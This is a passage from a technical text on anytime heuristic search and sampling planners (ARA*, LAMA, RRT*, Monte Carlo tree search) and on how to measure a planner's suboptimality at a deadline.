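The bound also limits how low the optimal cost can be. If w is 1.5 and the plan costs 12, the optimum is at least 12 / 1.5 = 8. The search can usually find a tighter lower bound with almost no extra computation. As Hansen and Zhou explain, any cheaper plan would have to pass through a state on the open list, so the lowest unweighted f on that list is a lower bound on the optimum. For the van it is 10, and 12 / 10 = 1.2, so the plan costs at most 20% more than the optimum. A lower bound of 10 from another program would give the same guarantee.

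### Tightening the bound with ARA\*

A designer could run weighted A\* with a high weight and then again with lower ones until time ran out, but each run would repeat most of the previous run's work. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun's *ARA\** introduced Anytime Repairing A\* (ARA\*), which reuses that work.

The first pass uses a high weight and expands each state at most once. If the search finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already expanded, it records the new cost and puts the state on a second list for the next pass. Likhachev and colleagues proved that the bound of w still holds. At the end of the pass, ARA\* publishes its plan with the smaller of two bounds: the weight, or the plan's cost divided by the lowest unweighted f on the two lists. It then lowers the weight, merges and re-sorts the lists, and searches again, expanding only states whose costs have changed since it last expanded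 them. If it completes a pass with w = 1, the plan is optimal. If the deadline comes first, the machine uses the last published plan.

For the van, the first pass at w = 1.5 publishes the 12-minute route with a bound of 1.2. Lowering the weight to 1 puts B ahead of the customer, so the second pass expands only B and publishes the 10-minute route. The two passes together expand three states, the same number as A\*. On a small example grid from Likhachev and colleagues, however, ARA\* needed 23 expansions to find the optimal path, compared with 20 for A\*.

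They also tested ARA\* on a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than 3 billion states. Starting at w = 3, ARA\* found a plan in about 0.05 seconds, while A\* ran out of memory. In a slightly simpler setting that A\* could handle, A\* took 5.3 minutes to find the optimal plan, and ARA\* took 5.5 minutes to reach it in small steps.

The next experiment assigned a higher cost to moving the joints near the base, which made the heuristic less informative, and started from w = 10. ARA\* reached a bound of 4.5 in 11.7 seconds. A series of separate searches took 27.4 minutes to reach the same bound, and Anytime A\*, which simply continues its first search, took 8.8 minutes. After half an hour, ARA\*'s plan had a cost of 200, and the other two methods' plans had costs of 220 and 223.

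ARA\*'s bound at that point was 3.92, so the optimal cost was at least 51. Given that bound, the plan's cost could have been anywhere from almost optimal to nearly four times the optimum. The other two plans had costs at least 10% above the optimum, since a plan with a cost of 200 existed. For an arm with 20 joints, the bound was still 14.9 after 90 seconds. A loose bound may come from a weak heuristic rather than a bad plan, so it is poor evidence that a planner did badly.

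### On vehicles, with a changing map

Likhachev and colleagues developed ARA\* for outdoor robots, whose plans have to cover speed and heading as well as position. On a site of about 91 by 94 metres, this gave over 20 million states. An optimal search took 11.196 seconds, while ARA\* found its first plan, at w = 2.5, in 0.556 seconds. Following that plan unchanged would have got the robot to its goal sooner than waiting for the optimal one, as long as the first plan took less than 10.6 seconds longer to drive. ARA\* kept working on the plan during the drive, and the plan was optimal 25 seconds after the robot received its goal.

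ARA\* has to start again if the map changes. *Anytime Dynamic A\** (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2005) added a way to repair the plan when the robot's sensors find a new obstacle or a gap in a wall. The planner searches backwards from the goal, so its stored costs remain valid as the robot moves. When the map changes, it updates the affected states and expands only those that could matter to the route. If the change is large, it can raise the weight again to get a rough plan quickly, so the reported bound may get looser mid-drive.

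The algorithm ran on two real vehicles. One, with two laser scanners, crossed an outdoor area without a map. The other, built on a Segway, drove back and forth across much of the Stanford campus. The 2005 paper describes the planning as real-time but gives no time limit for either vehicle. In the paper's simulation of a three-jointed arm with obstacles that appeared at random, planning for 1 second per step produced paths with an average cost about 10% higher than those of an optimal replanner with unlimited time. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge in 2007, later used the same algorithm to manoeuvre in parking lots.

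### Starting again on purpose

Reusing earlier work can also slow a search's progress toward better plans. After the first plan, the open list is full of states near the end of that plan, and their low h values keep them near the front even when the weight drops. *The Joy of Forgetting* (Richter, Thayer and Ruml, 2010) illustrates this with a grid where the heuristic underestimates the remaining cost from states on the left side. With a weight of 2, the search goes left and finds a plan of cost 6. If it continues with a weight of 1.5, it expands many states around the old path and finds another plan of cost 6. If it instead empties the open list and restarts, it soon tries a first step to the right and finds a plan of cost 5.

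The restarted search keeps the h value and the best known route for every state it has seen. In the planning experiments, computing h took 80% of the running time, so expanding a state again took little time.

In a talk of the same title, Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2009) trace the idea to the 2008 International Planning Competition, where planners had 30 minutes to find the best plan they could. Independent runs of weighted A\* seemed to do better than one continued search. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes in detail LAMA, which won its track that year. LAMA first runs a greedy search, which ranks states by h alone, and then restarts weighted A\* with a lower weight each time it finds a better plan. *LAMA 2008 and 2011* (Richter, Westphal and Helmert, 2011) reports that the first search in the 2011 version ignores action costs, because considering plan quality can leave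 more problems unsolved.

LAMA gets part of its guidance from *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. If a parcel can leave a city only by air, "the parcel is at the airport" is a landmark. LAMA estimates the remaining distance by counting the landmarks still to be achieved. This estimate is not admissible, because a single action may achieve two landmarks. The proof of the w bound therefore does not apply, and a LAMA plan found with w = 2 may have a cost far more than twice the optimum.

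| Search, when interrupted | Bound it can report |
| --- | --- |
| A\* | None, because it has no plan yet |
| Weighted A\* continued past its first plan, admissible h | Plan's cost divided by the lowest f on the open list |
| ARA\* | The same ratio, using both its lists, or the weight of the last finished pass if that is smaller |
| Anytime Dynamic A\* | The weight of the last finished pass, but nothing between a map change and the end of the repair |
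| Restarting weighted A\*, admissible h | Plan's cost divided by the best lower bound so far, if the program saved it before emptying the list |
| LAMA | None, unless it has exhausted the search space, in which case the plan is optimal |

*Anytime Heuristic Search* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) compared continuing, repairing (the ARA\* approach) and restarting on eight benchmarks, and repairing performed best overall. On one set of grid problems, where a search that had a perfect plan from the start would score 300, weighted A\* scored 263 when it continued, 288 when it restarted and 299 when it repaired. Grids offer many routes to the same state, so it helps to postpone expanding a state again. The bias towards the old plan caused trouble in only one of the eight benchmarks, a vacuuming robot. Thayer and Ruml had both worked on the restarting paper, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias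 against restarting. Restarts probably suit LAMA because its heuristics are slow to compute and often wrong in a systematic way.

### Waiting for the first plan

None of these algorithms lets a designer set the time to the first plan. A higher weight usually shortens the wait, but by how much depends on the obstacles and the heuristic. ARA\* limits the work in its first pass by expanding no state twice, but a limit of 20 million expansions is little use when a robot is moving. Cserna, Bogochow and colleagues point out in *Anytime versus Real-time Heuristic Search for On-line Planning* that some machines cannot wait at all. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air while its planner finishes.

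If the deadline is known beforehand, a contract algorithm can take it into account. Ruml describes one called Deadline-Aware Search, which estimates how much deeper it can search in the time left and sets aside states that seem too far from the goal. Suppose the search has time for 10,000 more expansions, and it typically expands 200 other states between generating a state and expanding it. It can then go about 50 steps deeper, so it sets aside any state that seems more than 50 steps from the goal. This makes the search more likely to find a plan by the deadline but does not guarantee that it will.

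*Real-time search* guarantees only that the next action will be ready by the deadline. Like Korf's Real-Time A\*, LSS-LRTA\* heads for the most promising state at the edge of what it has explored, but it searches until its time is up and can commit to several steps at once. Before moving, it raises the h values of the explored states to agree with what it found at the edge. These updates let it escape dead ends where a receding-horizon planner would stay stuck forever.

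Suppose a robot that looks one step ahead is at a junction. A dead end and the way out are each one minute away. The robot estimates that it would have 3 more minutes to go from the dead end and 4 from the way out. It compares 1 + 3 with 1 + 4, raises the junction's estimate to 4, and drives into the dead end. From there it can only go back to the junction, at 1 + 4, so it raises the dead end's estimate to 5. At the junction it now compares 1 + 5 with 1 + 4 and takes the way out. In a larger dead end, the robot may have to go over the same ground many times before the estimates are high enough for it to leave. Researchers call this *scrubbing*. Cserna and colleagues remark that it looks irrational to an observer, although the algorithm is working as designed.

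Researchers at the University of New Hampshire compared LSS-LRTA\*, a real-time search algorithm, with ARA\* in simulations of grid navigation, robots with and without inertia, and a double pendulum. They measured *goal achievement time*, the time from when the machine receives its goal to when it reaches it. A robot that plans for 3 seconds and drives for 10 therefore does worse than one that sets off at once and drives for 12, even though the first robot's path is better. LSS-LRTA\* did better in almost every case, because ARA\*'s shorter paths did not make up for its late start. The main exception was a map with a large box-shaped trap around the start. ARA\* searches backwards from the goal, so the trap barely slowed it. It lost this advantage on a symmetrical version of the map.

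The difference shrank as each action took longer, since both planners then had enough time to find good plans. ARA\* could not run on the pendulum because it searches backwards, which requires a way to compute which states could have led to a given one. But with real-time search, a robot with inertia sometimes crashed in long open spaces because it accelerated towards the goal and detected an obstacle too late to brake. The experiments show that a planner's suboptimality gap can be misleading when it leaves out planning time. They used simple heuristics and no physical robots, so they don't show that real-time search would be the better choice for a car.

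### Newer anytime searches

LAMA's design is still in use. In *DALAI*, Büchner, Christen and colleagues describe their entry in the 2023 planning competition as a reincarnation of LAMA that relies on landmarks alone. Other researchers have moved away from A\*, which always expands the most promising state on a single list. *Triangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) introduced an anytime algorithm that, in each round, expands one state at every depth it has already reached and then one at a new depth. This spreads the effort between early and late decisions, so a misleading heuristic is less likely to trap the search in one region.

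Lemons and colleagues gave each algorithm five minutes per problem. In sliding-tile puzzles and the blocks world, triangle search had better plans than ARA\* and a newer algorithm, AEES, at nearly every moment. It did badly when solutions were deep and the heuristic was accurate. Triangle search needs 1,275 expansions to reach depth 50, whereas a search that closely follows a good heuristic might need little more than 50. In most of the tests on sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping, at least one version of ARA\* had solved every problem before triangle search solved any. That result reversed when triangle search opened 500 new depths per round instead of one, but the change helped only slightly with a vacuuming robot, where triangle search was often the last to find a plan. Ruml says that a related algorithm, rectangle search, is well suited to problems where the heuristic has large local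 minima.

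## Sampling planners that are optimal only in the limit

With an admissible heuristic, an anytime search such as ARA\* can bound how far its plan is from the optimum. Two other widely used families of planners provide no such bound and are optimal only in the limit of unlimited sampling. One plans robot motion by sampling random positions, and the other chooses game moves by sampling random continuations.

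### Growing a tree of robot positions

A robot's *configuration* is the list of numbers that fixes its pose, such as the seven joint angles of an arm. Sampling planners need only a program that checks whether a short movement hits anything. They don't list every configuration or work out the shape of the obstacles.

The *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT), which LaValle and Kuffner developed around 2000, starts with a tree that holds only the robot's present configuration. It then repeats these steps:

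1. Pick a random configuration that is free of collisions.
2. Find the nearest configuration already in the tree.
3. Move from there towards the random one, by at most a fixed distance.
4. If the movement hits nothing, add its end point to the tree, linked to the configuration it came from.

Once the tree reaches the goal, the links back to the start form a path. If some path stays at least some fixed distance from every obstacle, the chance that RRT has not yet found a path falls exponentially with the number of samples.

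RRT may return a poor path, and more samples do not fix that. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, proved that the cost of RRT's best path converges, with probability one, to a value above the optimum. RRT never changes a link after adding it, so every path to a given region runs through branches that the tree grew early, when it had few configurations to choose from. Later samples only extend those branches. The final cost is random, so running RRT several times and keeping the lowest-cost path helps, but it doesn't guarantee convergence to the optimum either.

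### Rewiring and the connection radius

Karaman and Frazzoli's RRT\* adds the same configurations as RRT but chooses the links differently. It links each new configuration to whichever configuration in the tree within a certain radius gives the best path from the start, which may not be the nearest. Then it *rewires* the tree. If any neighbour would have a better path from the start through the new configuration, RRT\* replaces that neighbour's old link with one from the new configuration.

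Suppose a planner is adding a new configuration, N, to its tree. The nearest configuration, Q, is 1 metre from N and 7 metres from the start along the tree. Another, R, is 2 metres from N but only 4 metres from the start. RRT links N to Q, which gives a path of 8 metres from the start to N, while RRT\* links it to R, which gives a path of 6 metres. Suppose also that a third configuration, P, is 1.5 metres from N, and the tree's current path to P is 9 metres long. RRT\* relinks P to N, which shortens the path to P to 7.5 metres and the path to everything beyond P by 1.5 metres. RRT never relinks configurations, so its path to P would stay 9 metres long.

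Karaman and Frazzoli proved that, with this change, the cost converges to the optimum with probability one. Given the same random samples, RRT\* finds its first path at the same iteration as RRT, although each of its iterations takes longer.

How much longer depends on the radius. If it stayed fixed, the number of neighbours to check would grow in proportion to the tree. A radius that covered 1% of the space would mean about 10,000 collision checks per sample once the tree held a million configurations. RRT\* therefore shrinks the radius as the tree grows:

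r(n) = γ × (log n / n)^(1/d)

Here n is the number of configurations in the tree, d is the number of dimensions, and γ is a constant that must be large enough for the volume of free space. The radius also never exceeds RRT's maximum step. With this radius, the average number of neighbours grows only as log n.

Shrinking the radius faster would save more work but lose the guarantee. The typical distance between neighbouring samples is proportional to (1/n)^(1/d). If the radius shrank at the same rate, the length of each hop and its sideways error would both stay fixed multiples of that distance. A path whose hops go 1 unit forward and half a unit sideways is about 12% longer than a straight one, however small the units become. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that a related planner with such a radius does not converge to the optimum. The factor log n makes the hops longer relative to the spacing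 as n grows, which flattens the zigzags, though very slowly in high dimensions. For an arm with seven joints, going from a thousand samples to a million raises the ratio of radius to spacing by only about 10%.

In *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT\**, Solovey, Janson and colleagues (2019) identify a logical gap in the earlier proof for RRT\*, which concerns the order in which samples arrive. RRT\* considers a link between two configurations only when one of them is new. Samples along the best path are therefore sure to form a near-optimal branch only if they arrive in roughly the order the path visits them. Solovey and colleagues treat this order as an extra dimension, and their new proof replaces the exponent 1/d with 1/(d + 1).

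With the larger radius, the planner has to check more neighbours. If the constants are equal, the radius for a tree of 10,000 configurations in two dimensions is 3.2 times the original, which gives about ten times as many neighbours. At a million configurations, there are about 42 times as many. RRT\* with the original radius may still converge, but because of the gap, the 2011 proof no longer establishes that it does.

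### What a motion planner promises at the deadline

Karaman and Frazzoli proved that RRT\* and other planners of its kind have zero probability of finding an optimal path in a finite run, provided the optimal paths take up no volume, because random samples have zero probability of landing exactly on a line.

The exponential guarantee about finding any path does apply to finite runs, but it involves constants that the user doesn't know. For large enough n, the chance of having no path after n samples is below e^(−an), where a depends on the obstacles and the goal. If a is 0.001, 5,000 samples bring the chance of failure below 1%. If the only way through is a narrow gap and a is 0.00001, the same 5,000 samples guarantee only that the chance of failure is below about 95%.

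*Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020), a survey, notes that theorists have also studied near-optimality and rates of convergence. Finite-time results typically assume that a good path exists with some clearance from the obstacles. In 2020, for instance, Tsao, Solovey and Pavone worked out how many well-placed samples a roadmap planner needs for its path to be at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest path with clearance δ. The number of samples grows quickly with the dimension. Placing them a tenth of the range apart takes about 100 in two dimensions and ten million in seven. The guarantee also compares the planner's path only with paths that have that clearance, so it doesn't limit how much longer the path may be than a shortcut through a tighter gap.

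Because the theory guarantees little about the path a planner will have found by a deadline, engineers compare planners by plotting the cost of the best path against computing time. Wilson and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 for AORRTC, which finds a first path with a fast variant of RRT and uses the remaining time to improve it. On simulated tasks for arms with seven and eight joints, AORRTC took milliseconds to solve difficult problems that other asymptotically optimal planners could not reliably solve in seconds. Its paths also improved faster.

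The curve on such a plot can be flat even when the path is far from optimal. Suppose the best path runs through a gap that takes up one part in 100,000 of the space, and the planner needs one sample inside it. After 50,000 samples, there is a 61% chance that none has landed there, and the cost may have long been steady at the length of the best detour. As with weighted A\*, a lower bound on the cost is more informative. For path length, the straight-line distance to the goal is one such bound.

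### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search applies sampling to sequences of actions. It usually maximises a reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Starting from the present state, it repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

1. *Selection.* Go down the tree built so far, choosing an action at each state by a rule that weighs its past rewards against how seldom the search has tried it.
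2. *Expansion.* On reaching a state that is not in the tree, add it.
3. *Simulation.* Estimate the new state's value, originally by playing random actions until the game ended.
4. *Backup.* Add the result to the running average of every action on the way down.

When time runs out, the program plays one of the actions at the top of the tree, commonly the one it has tried most often.

The standard selection rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It chooses the action with the highest score:

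score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × √(ln n(s) / n(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average reward of the simulations in which the search took action a in state s. n(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, n(s, a) is the number of times it has taken a there, and c is a constant that the designer sets. The search tries every action once before it compares scores. On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the bonus and takes the action with the lowest score.

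Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. It has taken action A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.50. With c = √2, A scores 0.94 and B scores 1.18, so the search tries B again. With c = 0.4, A scores 0.696 and B scores 0.692, so the search chooses A. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) found that c = 0.4 worked well in chess.

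### The convergence claim and its repair

The formula comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem about choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that when a planner applies this rule at every state in the tree, the estimate at the top converges to the optimal value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to ln n / n, where n is the number of simulations.

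A state in a tree differs from a row of slot machines, whose payouts don't depend on when one plays them. The reward of an action near the top of the tree depends on what the search does further down, and that changes as the search learns. Shah, Xie and Xu found in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) that the proof relied on a lemma about conditionally independent quantities, which these rewards are not. The proof also needed large deviations from the average to be exponentially rare. Audibert and colleagues had shown in 2009 that this fails even for ordinary slot machines, where the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size.

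Shah and colleagues repaired the result by making the bonus proportional to n(s)^(1/4) / n(s, a)^(1/2), which has no logarithm. After 10,000 visits to a state, the numerator is 10, compared with about 3 in the original formula, and after a million visits it is 32, compared with 3.7. The search therefore returns to neglected actions much more often. They proved that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, except for the part caused by inaccurate estimates at the bottom of the tree. Halving the rest of the error takes four times as many simulations. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, already used a bonus proportional to n(s)^(1/2) / n(s, a), which also uses a power of n(s) instead of UCT's logarithm.

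Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls this rate dispiriting given the method's practical successes, and shows that a simpler approach converges faster. If a program treats each complete policy as one slot machine and chooses among them with the bandit rule, the error shrinks as ln n / n. But the program has to try every policy at least once. With two actions, ten states and a horizon of five, there are 2^50 policies, or about 10^15, so the faster rate has no practical use even for this tiny problem.

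Chang's other criticisms matter more. In the worst case, the time and memory that UCT needs depend on the number of states, although it is meant for problems with too many states to list. He also objects to the name "Monte Carlo" because the estimate at the top of the tree averages samples from many different policies, so the usual law of large numbers doesn't apply. He concludes that UCT still lacks theoretical support, except as a heuristic. That seems fair, since a convergence rate such as 1/√n leaves out a constant factor that may be enormous for a deep tree.

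### A tree that hides its best leaf

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree on which UCT does extremely badly. The tree is like a corridor with D doors. At each door, the planner can leave and collect a reward or carry on. The reward is 1 − 1/D at the first door, 1 − 2/D at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. A planner that passes every door gets a reward of 1.

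With three doors, the rewards for leaving are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Suppose the search uses c = √2 and, at each door, tries leaving before carrying on. The first simulation leaves at the first door and earns 2/3. The second carries on, leaves at the second door and earns 1/3. The third leaves at the first door again, and the fourth leaves at the last door and earns nothing. Carrying on from the first door now averages 1/6, compared with 2/3 for leaving there. The search leaves at the first door in the next three simulations, carries on in the eighth, and leaves at the first door in three more. The twelfth simulation is the first to pass all three doors.

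Trying all eight sequences of three choices would have been quicker. With four doors there are 16 sequences, and the same calculation gives 36 simulations, of which 26 leave at the first door. The early reward misleads the search because the search judges each branch by its average reward. Every visit further down the corridor collects less than the first door gives, so the more the search explores the right branch, the more evidence it has against that branch.

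Even after the search finds the reward of 1, leaving through the first door still has a higher average reward than continuing. With four doors, the search has by then continued past the first door ten times, with an average reward of 0.45, while leaving averages 0.75. It would take 12 more simulations, all reaching the end of the corridor, to make the two averages equal.

To pass door d in a long corridor, the search must have visited it so often that the bonus for carrying on outweighs the difference in average reward, which is at least 1/D. Because UCT's bonus is logarithmic, the number of visits to one door is at least exponential in the number of visits to the next, once those numbers are large enough. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proofs and extends them to the rule used in AlphaGo and its successors.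 In the table, p is the number of visits to a state and m is the number of times the search has taken the action.

| Bonus for an action | Rule | Simulations needed with D doors, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √(2 ln p / m) | UCT | A tower of exponentials, e^(e^(…)), whose height grows in proportion to D |
| √(√p / m) | Polynomial variant of UCT | 2^(2^k), with k = D − 2 − 4 log₂ D, rounded down |
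| c√p / (m + 1) | AlphaGo and AlphaZero, with both actions equally favoured at the start | 2^(2^k), with k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down |

For UCT, the argument gives at least 8 × 10^13 simulations for 16 doors, and a number with almost three trillion digits for 18 doors. For the AlphaZero rule with c = 2 and 20 doors, the formula gives 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77. (Orseau and Munos print 2^2048 for this case, which doesn't follow from their formula.) Trying every sequence of 20 choices would take about a million simulations.

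Shah and colleagues use a bonus with the same form as the polynomial variant, apart from constants that they adjust at each level. A planner with a proven convergence rate could therefore still take impractically long to converge.

Coquelin and Munos could make the search safe by giving actions near the top of the tree a bonus that grows exponentially with the depth below them. But this version divides its simulations almost evenly at the top for an exponentially long time, even if one branch always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. UCT would start sending most of its simulations to the better branch almost at once.

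Orseau and Munos note that the lower bounds don't apply to a program that never visits the same final state twice, which is easy to arrange when outcomes are certain. The bounds apply again if the tree continues forever behind each door. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses the same tree to illustrate the advantages of another search method, but warns that such examples don't show that the method is better in general, particularly where there are opponents or chance events.

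### Winning strategies and traps in games

The corridor is a worst case. Ramanujan and colleagues measured how UCT performs on trees where it eventually succeeds. They built artificial two-player games with 24 levels and two choices at each level, in which the planner had a winning strategy that depended on two critical moves. If it made both correctly, it won whatever else happened. Otherwise, the result was random. They counted the simulations until the estimated value at the top of the tree rose to 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, and stayed there.

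The time grew exponentially with the depth of the second critical move. For critical moves at depths d₁ and d₂, the results closely fitted

time = a × C^(d₁/2) + b × 2^(d₁/2) × C^((d₂ − d₁)/2)

where a and b are small constants and C is about 2.37. Moving the second critical move ten levels deeper multiplies the second term by about 75. The depth matters because of the opponent. As soon as the planner finds a winning reply to one of the opponent's moves, the opponent's side of the search switches to another, and the planner has to find a reply to that as well. Without an opponent, Ramanujan and colleagues argue, only the number of critical choices matters, because the planner can settle on any one path between them.

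They also built games with 20 levels in which the wrong first move looked better. After that move, the opponent had a winning strategy, but the average result was 0.5, compared with 0 after the right move. Each pair in the table gives the average number of simulations needed, first for searches whose earliest samples happened to favour the right move, then for searches whose earliest samples favoured the wrong one.

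| Planner's winning strategy | Opponent's strategy shallow | Opponent's strategy deep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | 36 / 148 | 560 / 3,800 |
| Middle | 950 / 1,000 | 7,900 / 13,000 |
| Deep | 16,000 / 16,000 | 30,000 / 33,000 |

An unlucky start takes many visits to correct because the planner averages the results. If an action averages 0.2 after 1,000 visits, raising its average to 0.7 takes another 1,667 visits, all with perfect results. Ramanujan and colleagues considered other ways of combining the results but found that the obvious alternative, passing only the best value up the tree, tends to be brittle.

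Monte Carlo tree search nevertheless transformed computer Go, and Ramanujan and colleagues remark that the worst-case results do not explain this success. The corridor is a poor guide to most games, probably because its best leaf lies behind an unbroken series of choices and the average is misleading at every one. If the averages at 20 successive choices were each as likely to mislead as not, independently, all 20 would mislead about once in a million cases. A single accurate average halfway along would draw the search toward the best leaf. In Go, a good position usually has many good continuations, so even random play from it tends to score better than random play from a bad one. Programs such as AlphaZero improve the odds further by using a neural network to suggest promising moves and to estimate a position's value in place of random play. The search may still be misled in some trees,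 and attackers have since found ways to beat very strong Go programs.

Shorter traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues define a *soft trap* as a position in which a plausible move lets the opponent force a significant advantage within a few moves. They compared exhaustive searches two and eight moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, on 50 complete grandmaster games. In 52% of the games, the two searches gave significantly different values for the best move in at least one position. In one example, the shallow search moves a king out of check to the corner, and a pawn advance then traps a rook.

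An exhaustive search eight moves deep finds every trap within that depth, whereas UCT samples unevenly and may barely examine the one reply that matters. In the chess experiments, UCT with 50,000 simulations and a good evaluation function was only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep with the same function. When Ramanujan and colleagues removed all chess knowledge from both sides, UCT scored between 74% and 96% against exhaustive searches that examined a similar number of positions. Good evaluation and few traps thus seem to be separate conditions for success. AlphaZero's later strength at chess shows that a much better evaluation can offset much of the disadvantage from traps.

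### Why a simulation count says little about one move

Makers of game programs often report the number of simulations per move. On average, a program plays better with more simulations, although in some positions deeper search makes the choice worse. The count is therefore weak evidence of how good a single move is. In the artificial games with 20 levels, 1,000 simulations were plenty when both strategies were shallow and far too few when both were deep, even though the trees were the same size.

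The total also can't be used to tell how the search divided its effort. In the corridor with four doors, 26 of the first 35 simulations ended at the first door, although there was nothing left to learn there after the first of them. Tolpin and Shimony (2014), in *Doing Better Than UCT*, argue that the formula itself causes this waste. The bandit rule is designed to limit the total loss over all plays, which is what a gambler wants. A planner loses nothing from a bad simulation, only from a bad final choice. It should therefore put more effort into comparing the leading actions at the top of the tree, and less into repeating the one it already prefers.

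Tolpin and Shimony tested two selection rules designed for choosing the final action, using them only at the root of the search tree and the usual rule below it. One gives half the simulations to the action that currently looks best and spreads the rest over the others. On randomly generated trees and on a standard problem about sailing across a lake, at least one of these rules beat UCT at every number of simulations they tried. Two programs that run the same number of simulations on the same problem can therefore differ in how good their moves are.

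Someone judging a particular move can learn more from the number of visits to each alternative, or from an exhaustive search a few moves deep, which would expose a short trap. Rerunning the search with a larger budget also helps if the preferred move changes, but an unchanged preference is weaker evidence. In the corridor with four doors, doubling the budget from 16 simulations to 32 leaves the preference for the first door unchanged, because the better route first appears on simulation 36.

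## Measuring the shortfall and choosing a time budget

An engineer needs an outside reference to measure a planner's shortfall. In the four-door corridor, comparing the search only with a longer run of itself could have missed the shortfall. The engineer also needs to test different running times, because a planner that produces a poor plan in a tenth of a second may produce a nearly optimal one in a full second.

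The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the objective, including the price of waiting and the cost of having no plan at all.
2. Choose a *reference solution*, whose cost stands in for the optimum.
3. Run the planner on many problems, at several time budgets, on the hardware it will use in deployment.
4. Report the distribution of the results as well as the mean.
5. Set the *time budget*, the limit on computation before the planner must act.

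The first step matters even though the planner already has an objective. If that objective differs from the customer's, the measured gap combines losses from bad search with losses from the wrong objective.

Testing at several time budgets is necessary because some planners benefit more than others from extra time. *LNS2+RL* (2024) compared programs that find collision-free paths for many robots at once. On a small, crowded map, raising the time limit from 20 to 60 seconds increased the success rate by 18% for LNS2+RL and by 4% for the older LNS2, but made no difference for two others, LaCAM and EECBS.

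The hardware matters as much as the time limit. Tests on a laptop can't show how a scheduler will behave on Perseverance's slow, shared processor. Evaluators who want to compare programs fairly, by contrast, usually run each one in an isolated environment, as does the platform described in *Online Submission and Evaluation System Design for Competition Operations* (2025).

A mean can hide the failures that matter most. A planner whose plans always cost 2% more than the reference has the same average as one that matches the reference on 98 problems out of 100 and doubles the cost on the other two. Average running times can hide failures too. A car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans in an hour, so if one run in a thousand misses the deadline, the car is without a fresh plan 36 times in that hour, even if the average running time is only 40 milliseconds.

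### Choosing a reference

The exact optimum is the best reference wherever someone can compute it, which usually means on small problems. The danger lies in assuming that the gap stays the same on larger ones. Korf's solutions were twice the optimal length on the two smaller sliding-tile puzzles, but about four times the estimated optimum on the 24 Puzzle. (The comparison is rough, because the lookahead varied.)

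For larger problems, an engineer can compute a lower bound from a *relaxed problem*, which is the original with some requirement removed. Every solution to the original also solves the relaxed version, so the relaxed optimum is never higher than the original one. For a round of deliveries, one can drop the requirement that the roads form a loop and find the shortest network that connects all the addresses, which takes little computing. With four addresses at the corners of a square with sides of 1 km, the shortest round is 4 km and the shortest network is 3 km. Judged by that bound, the shortest round appears to be up to 33% too long. A lower bound can therefore overstate a planner's shortfall, but it never understates it.

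Measuring against the best known solution has the opposite bias and can understate the gap. If everyone who tried the problem used the same kind of planner, they may all have missed the same better plan. Whenever someone finds a better solution, the reference changes and every planner's measured gap grows.

The easiest option is to give the same planner far more time, since this needs no other software. However, it reveals only the part of the gap that more time can remove. For the trajectory optimiser that settled on the wrong side of the obstacle, the measured gap would be zero.

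These references are more useful in combination. Let C be the cost of the planner's plan, U the cost of the best plan known, and L a lower bound. The optimum lies somewhere from L to U, so

C − U ≤ suboptimality gap ≤ C − L

If a plan costs 80, the best known costs 79 and the lower bound is 75, the gap is between 1 and 5. A large value of C − U proves that the planner did badly, and a small value of C − L proves that it did well. If C − U is near zero and C − L is large, the planner may be excellent or poor, and the engineer should improve the references before touching the planner. A longer search may lower U, and a less drastic relaxation may raise L. (Some searches, such as ARA\*, report a lower bound of their own.)

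### How the planning competition keeps score

The International Planning Competition, which researchers have held every few years since 1998, often scores planners on problems whose optimal costs are unknown. Its satisficing tracks reward low-cost plans. In the 2023 numeric tracks, a planner's score on a solved problem is C\*/C, where C is the cost of the planner's lowest-cost plan and C\* is the cost of a reference plan. A plan that costs 80 against a reference of 79 scores 0.99. An unsolved problem scores 0, and the planner's total is the sum over all problems.

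Because the cost is in the denominator, a given increase in cost lowers the score less when the plan is already expensive. Going from the reference cost to twice that cost loses half a point, but going from ten times to twenty times loses only a twentieth of a point. That suits a contest, where one very bad plan should not decide the ranking, but it suits a delivery company less well, because the company pays the full cost of a bad plan.

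The score is only as accurate as C\*. The International Planning Competition's *IPC 2023* reports that the organisers of the 2023 learning track obtained reference costs from domain-specific solvers, other competition planners, and LAMA run with 8 hours and 32 GiB of memory. Entrants had 30 minutes and 8 GiB. Giving LAMA sixteen times as long is an example of the extra-time method, and the domain-specific solvers help reveal weaknesses that the general planners share.

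The planner Scorpion Maidu won the classical satisficing track in 2023 with 71.86 points from 140 problems, an average of 0.51. A planner would have about the same average if it solved every problem at twice the reference cost, or if it matched the reference cost on half the problems and failed on the rest. Someone choosing a planner needs the scores for individual problems to tell these cases apart.

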